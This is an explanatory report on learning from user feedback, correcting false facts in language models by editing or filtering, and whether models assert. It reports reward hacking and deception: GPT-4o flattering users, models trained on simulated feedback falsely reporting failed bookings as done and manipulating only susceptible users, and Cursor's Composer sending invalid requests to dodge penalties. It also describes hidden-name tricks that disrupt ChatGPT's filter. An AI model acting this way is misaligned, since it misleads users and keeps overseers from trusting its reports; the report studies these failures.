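GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when user approval becomes a reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best source on what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

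An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. If clicks make up 25% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.875 to 0.70. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. Two changes that each shifted 25% of the total weight toward user approval would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

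OpenAI's automatic tests of the update mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the results of the automatic and A/B tests.

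The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI uses such tests to measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The training had just rewarded the model for getting better clicks, so good test results showed mainly that the training had worked. To find out whether users liked the wrong things, OpenAI would have needed a measure that didn't depend on their approval.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it places in the context of every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

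OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version before release.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may well reduce flattery that people tire of, but it does less to reduce false facts, since a user who never finds out that the model gave a wrong birthday stays satisfied.

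The account is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks and how much from the other changes.

### Different answers for susceptible users

The GPT-4o update gave every user the same flattering model. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that training on approval can also produce a model that behaves badly only toward some people. They used reinforcement learning to train small models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as conversations about personal problems and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive, for example by reporting failed bookings as successful and by encouraging harmful habits in users who welcomed it.

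The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognize these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving appropriately with the rest. If manipulation earns approval from susceptible users and disapproval from others, a model that can tell them apart gets the highest reward by manipulating only the susceptible ones.

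Ordinary testing can easily miss such behavior. If a tester reads 100 random conversations and 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none of them. If it contains two or three, they barely change the average score. Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad answers, helped in some of the experiments but led to subtler manipulation in others.

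Real users are harder to learn from than these simulated ones. Li and colleagues checked whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do. Feedback from simulated users met all these conditions on 97.0% of tasks, but feedback from real users did so on only 50.4%. A model trained on real feedback might therefore learn such distinctions more slowly. The incentive would be the same, though, and a large product collects far more feedback than any experiment.

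### Whether conversation logs improve a model

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from what users write in ordinary conversations. Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting exchanges in which the user had criticized an answer. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the collected exchanges, wrote new answers to the same questions, sometimes with the user's criticism in its context and sometimes without. The researchers then fine-tuned two older models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time.

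GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exchanges written by people, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Towards praised answers, away from criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
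| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers after criticism, written without seeing it | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers after criticism, written with it | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the users' criticism gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than ignoring the criticism, and Vicuna scored lower than before training. Randomly chosen conversations worked best on WildBench, so a large part of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that users' wishes are already clear in WildBench questions, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

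Some of the noise came from how the researchers found feedback, which was by having GPT-4o-mini search the logs. Compared with the researchers' own labels on full conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is good and the grading is at fault. They started with 500 difficult questions, mainly on programming and mathematics, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or replacing a name. Two models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error.

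The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They first removed requests that reflect only one person's taste, such as asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed version |
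|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped every time. Even just telling a model that its answer was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, raised the repair rate by 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen on a smaller set of planted errors.

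The last column covers only cases where feedback led to a repair and the attempt without feedback failed. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions and could also call a tie. On real feedback, it chose the repaired version of Gemini 3 Flash's answers only about a third of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge was influenced by changes in style, and that models were worse at recognizing repairs of errors they couldn't fix alone. A developer who relied on such a judge would conclude that the feedback was useless.

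This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' results, since they also used models as graders. The blind spot should matter most on hard questions, which fits the drop on WildBench. But nobody has regraded those answers to check, and on MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the highest scores to training with feedback.

The results on real feedback are also weaker than they look. A model judged whether each revision addressed the user's complaint. Its judgments agreed well with a person's on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on real feedback (0.24). A revision can also address the complaint and still be false if the user was mistaken.

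The main difference between the two studies is that Liu and colleagues changed the model's weights, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the feedback in its context. A correction can fix the answer it refers to without making the model more accurate on other questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training but didn't test this.

Li and colleagues trained on real feedback and treated necessary corrections and optional refinements differently. One small set of added weights learned the corrections as default behavior, and a second learned when to refine a finished answer and when to leave it alone. For Ministral 3, a model with 14 billion weights, the share of prompts on which it followed all instructions rose by 3.8 percentage points in total. Training both the corrections and the refinements together as default behavior gave a score 2.1 points lower than training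 them separately.

The model's score on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, didn't improve. The researchers point out that the logs contained little material of that kind. The users' feedback had taught the model to do more of what people ask for but hadn't added to its knowledge.

### When the user can check the result

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model trains every night on its users' reactions. The experiments used simulated users and very small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. In 127 runs of up to a year, the model worked on tasks by day. A judge then picked the attempts that seemed successful, and the model trained on those.

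Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the score measured how well each purchase matched the request. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work and could see the user's comments, the average score over five runs reached 52 around day 6, then fell back to near its starting level by day 14 and was 5 after a year.

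Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the interactions from only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge treated politeness as approval. In one case, the model bought nothing, the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the highest possible score. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Their performance fell to nearly zero the next day and never recovered.

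A later version first checked whether the user's reaction clearly judged the result. It misread only 1.0% of cases where users gave up or complained politely as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs with this check stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though nearly all their training examples were correct. Clear approval was so rare that they had only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp hasn't established whether that caused the decline.

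A second test used a customer-service simulation. Customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked the model when it had charged the wrong card or missed a detail. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

Training on true outcomes also lowered that model's success rate, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The 80% matters more here. The customers didn't know that the model had failed, so reading their reactions better could not have lowered that figure much.

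Kongsilp therefore advises developers to trust a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, to ignore unclear reactions, and to add verified outcomes where they exist. The models were tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems. The advice is still sensible because it depends on what users can see, not on model size. For example, if a model gives Kalai's birthday, a thumbs-up from Kalai is good evidence that the date is right, while one from a stranger who doesn't know the date is almost none.

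### Retraining several times a day

Programmers can check many results quickly, which makes coding tools well suited to learning from users. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Each cycle of releasing a new version, collecting users' reactions and training again took one and a half to two hours.

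In the example Cursor gave, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A penalty for wrong answers creates the same kind of threshold, but for the chance that an answer is correct.

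According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss, which is an improvement for people who find interruptions annoying. But the figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct, since a programmer can accept a line with a bug in it.

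In 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, with new versions as often as every five hours. In a test on real users, the model's edits were about 2% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages were about 3% less common. An edit that remains is better evidence than a click, because the programmer has had time to run it.

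Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a request in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid requests, so the model learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor then counted invalid requests as failures. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward again.

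## Repairing one known error

Suppose a model always gives 15 June as Adam Kalai's birthday. He reports the error to the developer with the correct date, which is in autumn, and the developer believes him and wants to fix it. Reported errors can be far worse. Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, describes a man who said ChatGPT had accused him of killing his children. The available repairs are much the same in both cases.

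### Why more training may not remove it

The obvious repair is to add the right answer to the next round of training, but the other examples in its batch will usually outweigh it. A training program averages the adjustments from a whole batch of examples before it changes the weights, so in a batch of 512, Kalai's correction supplies one 512th of the average. The other examples usually outweigh it even though its adjustment is larger than most, because the adjustment grows with the error. A right answer to which the model gave a probability of 1% produces an adjustment about 20 times as large as one to which it gave 95%.

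Later batches can also undo the change. The model doesn't store each birthday in separate weights, so training on other people's biographies adjusts many of the weights that produce its answer about Kalai's birthday.

The correction also covers only one way of asking. Users may ask how old Kalai is, or request his horoscope or a list of computer scientists born in June. A model can learn to answer "When was Adam Kalai born?" correctly and still wrongly include him in that list.

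### What counts as a repaired error

A single right answer is therefore poor evidence of a repair. An error is repaired if the answer changes, the answers that depend on it change too, no new errors appear, and the change persists in the next version of the model.

| Condition | Test for Kalai's birthday |
|---|---|
| The answer changes | The model gives the right date however the user words the question |
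| Its consequences change | On 1 August, the model doesn't count this year's birthday in his age. It judges "Kalai was born in June" to be false |
| Nothing else breaks | Other people's birthdays, and other facts about Kalai, stay as they were |
| The change lasts | The next version passes the same tests |

If the model stops giving 15 June but doesn't give the right date either, the developer has withdrawn the statement rather than corrected it. Kalai may prefer that, since his birthday is private information.

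The developer can only test a sample of questions. If the model passes on 100 randomly chosen wordings, its failure rate on such wordings could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

### Notes and sources

The shallowest repair is to put a note with the right date in the model's context. A note in the memory feature of Kalai's account would help only him, so the developer would put it in the system prompt, as OpenAI did with its emergency fix for GPT-4o. The model can then use that date to work out his age.

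A system prompt can't hold a correction for everyone who needs one. With 100,000 corrections of 20 tokens each, the model would have to read two million tokens before every answer. A developer could instead list only the names of people who want the model to say nothing about them. Binns and Edwards (2024) discuss this option in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*. They expect such instructions to help somewhat but not to be foolproof, and warn that the instructions may block useful information.

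Retrieval avoids the length problem by searching a collection of documents and adding only relevant text to the context. The search returns Kalai's corrected record for a question about his birthday but not for one about Einstein's. But a request for computer scientists born in June doesn't name Kalai, so the search may miss his record, leaving the model to rely on weights that still favor 15 June. The model can also misreport a source in its context, as Fan and colleagues found.

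### Blocking a name

A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or coming out of the model. In late 2024, users discovered that when certain names came up, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" or showed an error message, then ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributes the behavior to a hard-coded filter on the output.

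Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person to have OpenAI filter false statements about him out of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had claimed that he had been in prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to add the filter after he threatened to sue. It stopped the false story, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling users what Hood had really done.

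It also blocked true answers on unrelated subjects. Zittrain, a co-founder of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said ChatGPT failed on any question "for which my name is the answer" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024), which would include a question about who founded the center.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. ChatGPT at first refused to mention any David Mayer, so a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used it to sort a class list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. 404 Media found that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered the error, as you would expect if a filter checks the output.

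Such a filter lets outsiders disrupt the product. Riley Goodside of Scale AI hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

The filter didn't change the model's weights. The same names caused no errors when developers used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so other companies' products could still have repeated the false statements. The filter also doesn't block a false story that leaves out the name, such as one about "the mayor in the bribery case".

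Checking only the user's question would be weaker still. A website article about whether AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films quoted Binns as a professor at Cambridge. He works at Oxford and had never spoken to the site. Whoever generated the article probably didn't ask about Binns, so filtering questions for his name would have missed it. Binns and Edwards conclude that filtering prompts for a name is not enough, because any text can be a prompt and the output is partly random.

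A narrower filter could look for the false claim instead of the name, and block only answers that give Kalai's birthday as 15 June. It would remove much less true information, but it would have to recognize the claim in every form, including "the day after 14 June" and "he's a Gemini". At best, it would remove the false date without supplying the correct one.

### Fine-tuning on the correction

A developer can change the weights by training the model briefly on the correction alone, in many wordings, until it gives the right date. This avoids the averaging in ordinary training. But such training doesn't specify what should stay unchanged, and the easiest way to make Kalai's date more probable may be to make it more probable for everyone with a similar name or job.

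Developers can limit the damage by mixing in examples of other facts or by restricting how much each weight can change. But with a tight restriction, the correction may work only for the wording used in training.

### How ROME changes one fact

Weight editing is meant to avoid this trade-off by calculating the change to the weights instead of finding it through training. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

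A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Attention modules carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward modules process each token separately. To find out where a fact enters the calculation, the researchers ran the model three times on an unfinished sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

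1. They ran it normally, so that it predicted "Seattle", and saved every hidden state.
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable.
3. They kept the noise but restored one saved hidden state, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

They repeated the third run for each hidden state in turn. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward modules in the middle layers.

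ROME treats part of one such module, a table of weights W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k* is the module's internal state at the end of the name "Adam Tauman Kalai", averaged over several random openings of the text. The value is what the module passes on about him. An optimization program searches for a new value v* that makes the rest of the model produce the right date, while its continuation of "Adam Tauman Kalai is a" changes as little as possible. ROME then changes the weights so that the key gives the new value:

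new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C summarizes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the formula implies that the module's output changes by:

(v* − Wk*) × overlap, where overlap = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Kalai's own key has an overlap of 1, so it gets the full correction. A key with an overlap of 0 gets none, and one with an overlap of 0.2 gets a fifth. People whose keys resemble Kalai's are therefore the most likely to have their birthdays changed by mistake.

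The method uses average tracing results to choose which layer to edit, rather than tracing each fact separately. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, the default is layer 6. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at about the layers that tracing had identified, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating facts and editing them.

"Rank-one" means the change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this structure can reveal which layer someone edited and what kind of fact they changed. If a developer publishes the weights, others may therefore be able to detect an edit made to protect someone's privacy.

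### The original tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An unedited model is unlikely to give these answers, so a new answer must come from the edit. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The last column gives the share of similar subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer remained more probable than the inserted one.

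| Method | New answer beats old | Same, reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with restricted weights | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning spread the false fact to many similar subjects, and restricting the fine-tuning made the model's recall of that fact depend on how the prompt was worded. ROME largely avoided both problems. It limited the spread by an even wider margin in GPT-J, which favored the true fact on 83.0% of prompts about similar subjects before editing, 10.3% after fine-tuning, and 78.9% after ROME.

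These scores are lenient because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. The researchers also found that edits work in only one direction. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Seattle doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Correcting Kalai's birthday would therefore need a second edit for questions that give the date and ask whose birthday it is.

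ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, finds a key and a new value for each fact in a batch, then calculates a single change for all of them. It minimizes:

error on the edited facts + λ × change in other facts

The weight λ sets how strongly the method protects other facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several middle layers. With many facts in a batch, it generally can't give every key exactly its new value, so it trades off accuracy among the edits.

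### Edits in realistic use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used editing for its intended purpose of correcting a model's wrong answers. With Llama 2, six methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions, compared with about 96% on the field's usual tests.

Most of the gap comes from two features of the usual tests. They feed the model the correct answer token by token, so it only has to predict "Röntgen" after seeing "Wilhelm Conrad". They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the model could decide when to stop, ROME's success rate in one comparison fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model began with the right answer, "April 1st", and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Other answers just repeated the right name several times, which a reader might forgive, so the stricter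 test may be slightly too harsh.

The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. GRACE and WISE store corrections in added modules and leave the original weights unchanged. The last two columns give results after 1,000 successive corrections.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic, reworded | After 1,000 edits | Unrelated facts right after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
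| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

A single edit did little harm to unrelated facts, so a developer who wanted to fix only Kalai's birthday would have a fair chance with ROME. But a popular product receives many error reports, and after 1,000 edits, ROME and MEMIT had ruined the model. GRACE did no harm, but its corrections rarely took effect outside the exact wording of the edit.

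Each edit disturbs the ones before it. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, the success rate for the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT did best when it made them all in one batch, but no method they tried in batches reached 30%. Waiting to collect a large batch also leaves errors in place for longer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, got much better results from repeated editing. They used MEMIT with an added safeguard meant to preserve earlier edits along with other facts. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 still produced the new answer 98.2% of the time on one set of facts. Collapse after 1,000 edits is therefore avoidable, at least when success means producing the right words.

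### Whether the consequences change

The same study found that producing the right words is a weak test of an edit. One of its edits changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The researchers then had the edited model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would contradict the edit. They also reversed the test by editing with the "is not" sentence and asking the ordinary question. Finally, they asked the model whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true.

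The table shows MEMIT's results with Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on four sets of facts. A good edit would score high in the first and last columns and low in the middle two.

| Set of facts | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Edited with "is not", new answer after "is" | Judges the new fact correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 37.3% |
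| ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 39.4% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 14.9% |

ROME's design may explain this. The model processes text from left to right, so the words after a name can't affect the hidden state at the name. "Darrieux is" and "Darrieux is not" therefore use the same key and receive the same new value. Only later steps can account for the "not", and the edit doesn't train them to do so. An edit with the sentence "Kalai's birthday is not 15 June" might well strengthen the model's association between Kalai and that false date.

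Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that editing mostly creates a shortcut from a name to a word. The results in the last column support this conclusion. On three of the four sets, the model usually labeled the new fact false, even though it often gave that fact as its answer. The negation results are less clear because the main results give no figures for unedited models, which may also complete "is not" with a fact they have learned. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited models seldom completed "is not" with the new answer, which doesn't fit the claim in the paper's introduction that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four sets of facts.

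Edited models have even more trouble with consequences that take several steps to work out. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which edited models often failed at questions that combine the new fact with another one. "How old is Kalai?" is such a question, because answering it requires both his date of birth and today's date. Liu, Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which carefully written prompts brought back the old answer.

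All these experiments used openly available models with at most 8 billion weights, and many of the inserted facts were false. An edit that contradicts everything else the model has learned about a subject may be harder to make consistent than a true correction. This difference probably matters little for an obscure birthday, since the model has learned almost nothing that would support either date.

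### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Deleting the text and retraining from scratch does this reliably, but takes too much computation for one complaint. Approximate methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text to make it less probable, and train normally on other text to limit the damage.

Unlearning suits a birthday that a model learned from one misprinted page. But if no page gives Kalai's birthday, the model made up 15 June, and there is no text to unlearn. The developer can still lower the probability of that date directly, but this helps little. Suppose the model gives 40% to 15 June, 1% to the right date and 59% to the other dates. If unlearning removes 15 June and the rest keep their proportions, the right date rises only to 1.7%, so the model will almost certainly name another wrong day.

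Meng and colleagues warn that editing has a similar problem, because a model with a corrected fact will still guess at others. To withdraw the birthday, a developer would have to train the model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving the date. Unlearning is better suited to removing private or copyrighted text, because no correct answer has to replace it.

Deleting the whole model would remove the error. After ChatGPT described Alexander Hanff as dead, OpenAI apparently responded to his first request by filtering his name. He then demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Binns and Edwards, OpenAI doesn't seem to have complied.

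### The next version

A weight edit works only on the set of weights it was calculated for. If the developer trains a new model from scratch, Kalai's key and value will be different, so the developer has to remember to make the edit again and calculate a new one. Unlearning has the same weakness unless the developer also deletes the text from the training data.

Repairs outside the weights last longer. A filter or a corrected record can stay in place when the model changes, although the new model may phrase the false claim in a way the filter misses or use the record less reliably. Developers can reuse example answers in the next round of training, but these have the weaknesses described at the start of this section. Publishing Kalai's correct birthday on a web page would put it into future training data, but one page may not be enough for a model to learn it, and he may not want it online.

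If Kalai is willing to have his birthday known, the best option is probably a corrected record that the product retrieves when someone asks about him. With this record, the model gives the right date for most wordings of the question, can work out his age, and doesn't change its answers about other people's birthdays. It will still fail on some questions that don't name him, such as a request for a list of computer scientists born in June. The developer should therefore save the test questions with the record and run them on every new version, so that Kalai doesn't have to check each release himself.

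## Who answers for a particular false statement

The repairs described so far work only if the developer believes the complaint and wants to act on it. If the developer refuses, a person whose birthday the model gets wrong needs someone who is accountable to him. That could be the model, its developer, or the user who passed the answer on. Philosophers have mostly asked whether a model can state anything at all, while courts and regulators have asked which company must pay for, correct or explain a false statement.

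### What it takes to assert something

To assert something is to present it as true. If a woman tells a friend that Kalai was born on 15 June, the friend can ask how she knows, and will trust her less if the date is wrong. She isn't asserting anything if she reads the same sentence aloud to test a microphone.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current language models can't assert. The argument has five steps:

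1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative.
2. It can assert only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.
3. A model with only pretraining lacks the descriptive function. At most, its outputs are supposed to be likely text.
4. A model tuned for correctness may have the descriptive function, but the people who use it can't sanction it.
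5. So neither kind of model can assert.

Most of the dispute concerns sanction. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) explains that, for Butlin and Viebahn, sanction requires that listeners track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can learn which chatbots are unreliable, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that some models may be sensitive to credibility, since human ratings shape them during training. Their case therefore depends on the claim that losing credibility isn't bad for a model.

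They illustrate it with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, but it seems odd to say anybody has sanctioned it. Butlin and Viebahn don't define what it would take for a system to have interests, but they suggest the system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think current models meet either condition.

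### Whether a lower reward is a sanction

Reinforcement learning is much like recalibrating the thermometer on a larger scale, because the training program only uses the reward to calculate a change to the weights. It still looks a bit like punishment, since a wrong guess at Kalai's birthday gets a lower reward than a right one.

A defender of AI assertion could reply that low rewards are bad for a model because training aims at high ones. But a blunt edge is bad for a knife in the same sense, and letting a knife go blunt does not sanction it. The reply would be stronger with good evidence that models have preferences that training can frustrate. Because there is no agreed account of interests, the claim that low rewards are not sanctions is the least secure part of Butlin and Viebahn's argument, although it seems right for a model that only receives a lower reward for getting a date wrong.

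Butlin and Viebahn also require that sanctions come from the agents the speaker interacts with, and the training reward does not. A rater, a reward model or a checking program supplies that reward before release, and the person who later reads the false birthday has no part in it. If she clicks thumbs-down, the weights of the model she is using don't change. If she stops trusting the model, only the company loses anything.

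Whether the audience or someone else penalizes a false statement may not matter much for assertion. Editors discipline reporters more often than readers do, but a reporter still asserts what he writes, because he can lose his job and reputation either way. The difference matters much more for accountability. A misled reader can demand a correction from the newspaper, but a reward given to a language model in training does nothing for a user whom the model misleads months later.

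Moreover, a false statement often harms someone other than the person who reads it. When a stranger asks a chatbot about Kalai, Kalai isn't in the conversation and may never learn of it. Even if readers could penalize models perfectly, he would still have no remedy.

### Accounts that don't require sanction

Other theories of assertion make it easier for a model to count as asserting something. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), sort them into four families, which define an assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it.

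If effects determine what counts as an assertion, a false birthday may be one whenever a reader comes to believe it. If causes do, the answer depends on what happens inside the model. Williams and Bayne cite experiments on Llama models that found patterns of internal activity tracking whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, which is some evidence of states resembling beliefs. If an assertion requires commitment, a model meets that standard fairly well during a conversation, when it can defend or retract an answer, but poorly afterward, when nothing holds it to what it wrote.

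Some theories that Williams and Bayne mention define assertion by its function of giving hearers true beliefs. On such a view, a model tuned for correctness could make assertions even if nobody could sanction it. Cappelen and Dever expect that philosophers who remove the merely human features from their theories will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne are skeptical. Somebody would have to write the revised theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and Cappelen and Dever do neither.

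Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and has those only in part. They argue that chatbots also partly meet the requirements, but with a different mixture of abilities. Chatbots can respond to correction, as the thermometer can, but they can also explain and defend an answer and switch between fact and fiction.

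This describes chatbots better than a yes or no does, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. A toddler's parents deal with the consequences of her mistakes.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) compares talking to a chatbot with a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot's outputs have a meaning that they literally lack. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Even if Mallory is right, a reader can come away with a false belief about a real person.

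### Speaking through the model

If the model doesn't assert anything itself, perhaps somebody asserts through it. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel. In 2013, Nickel described a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a store for flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel argued that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

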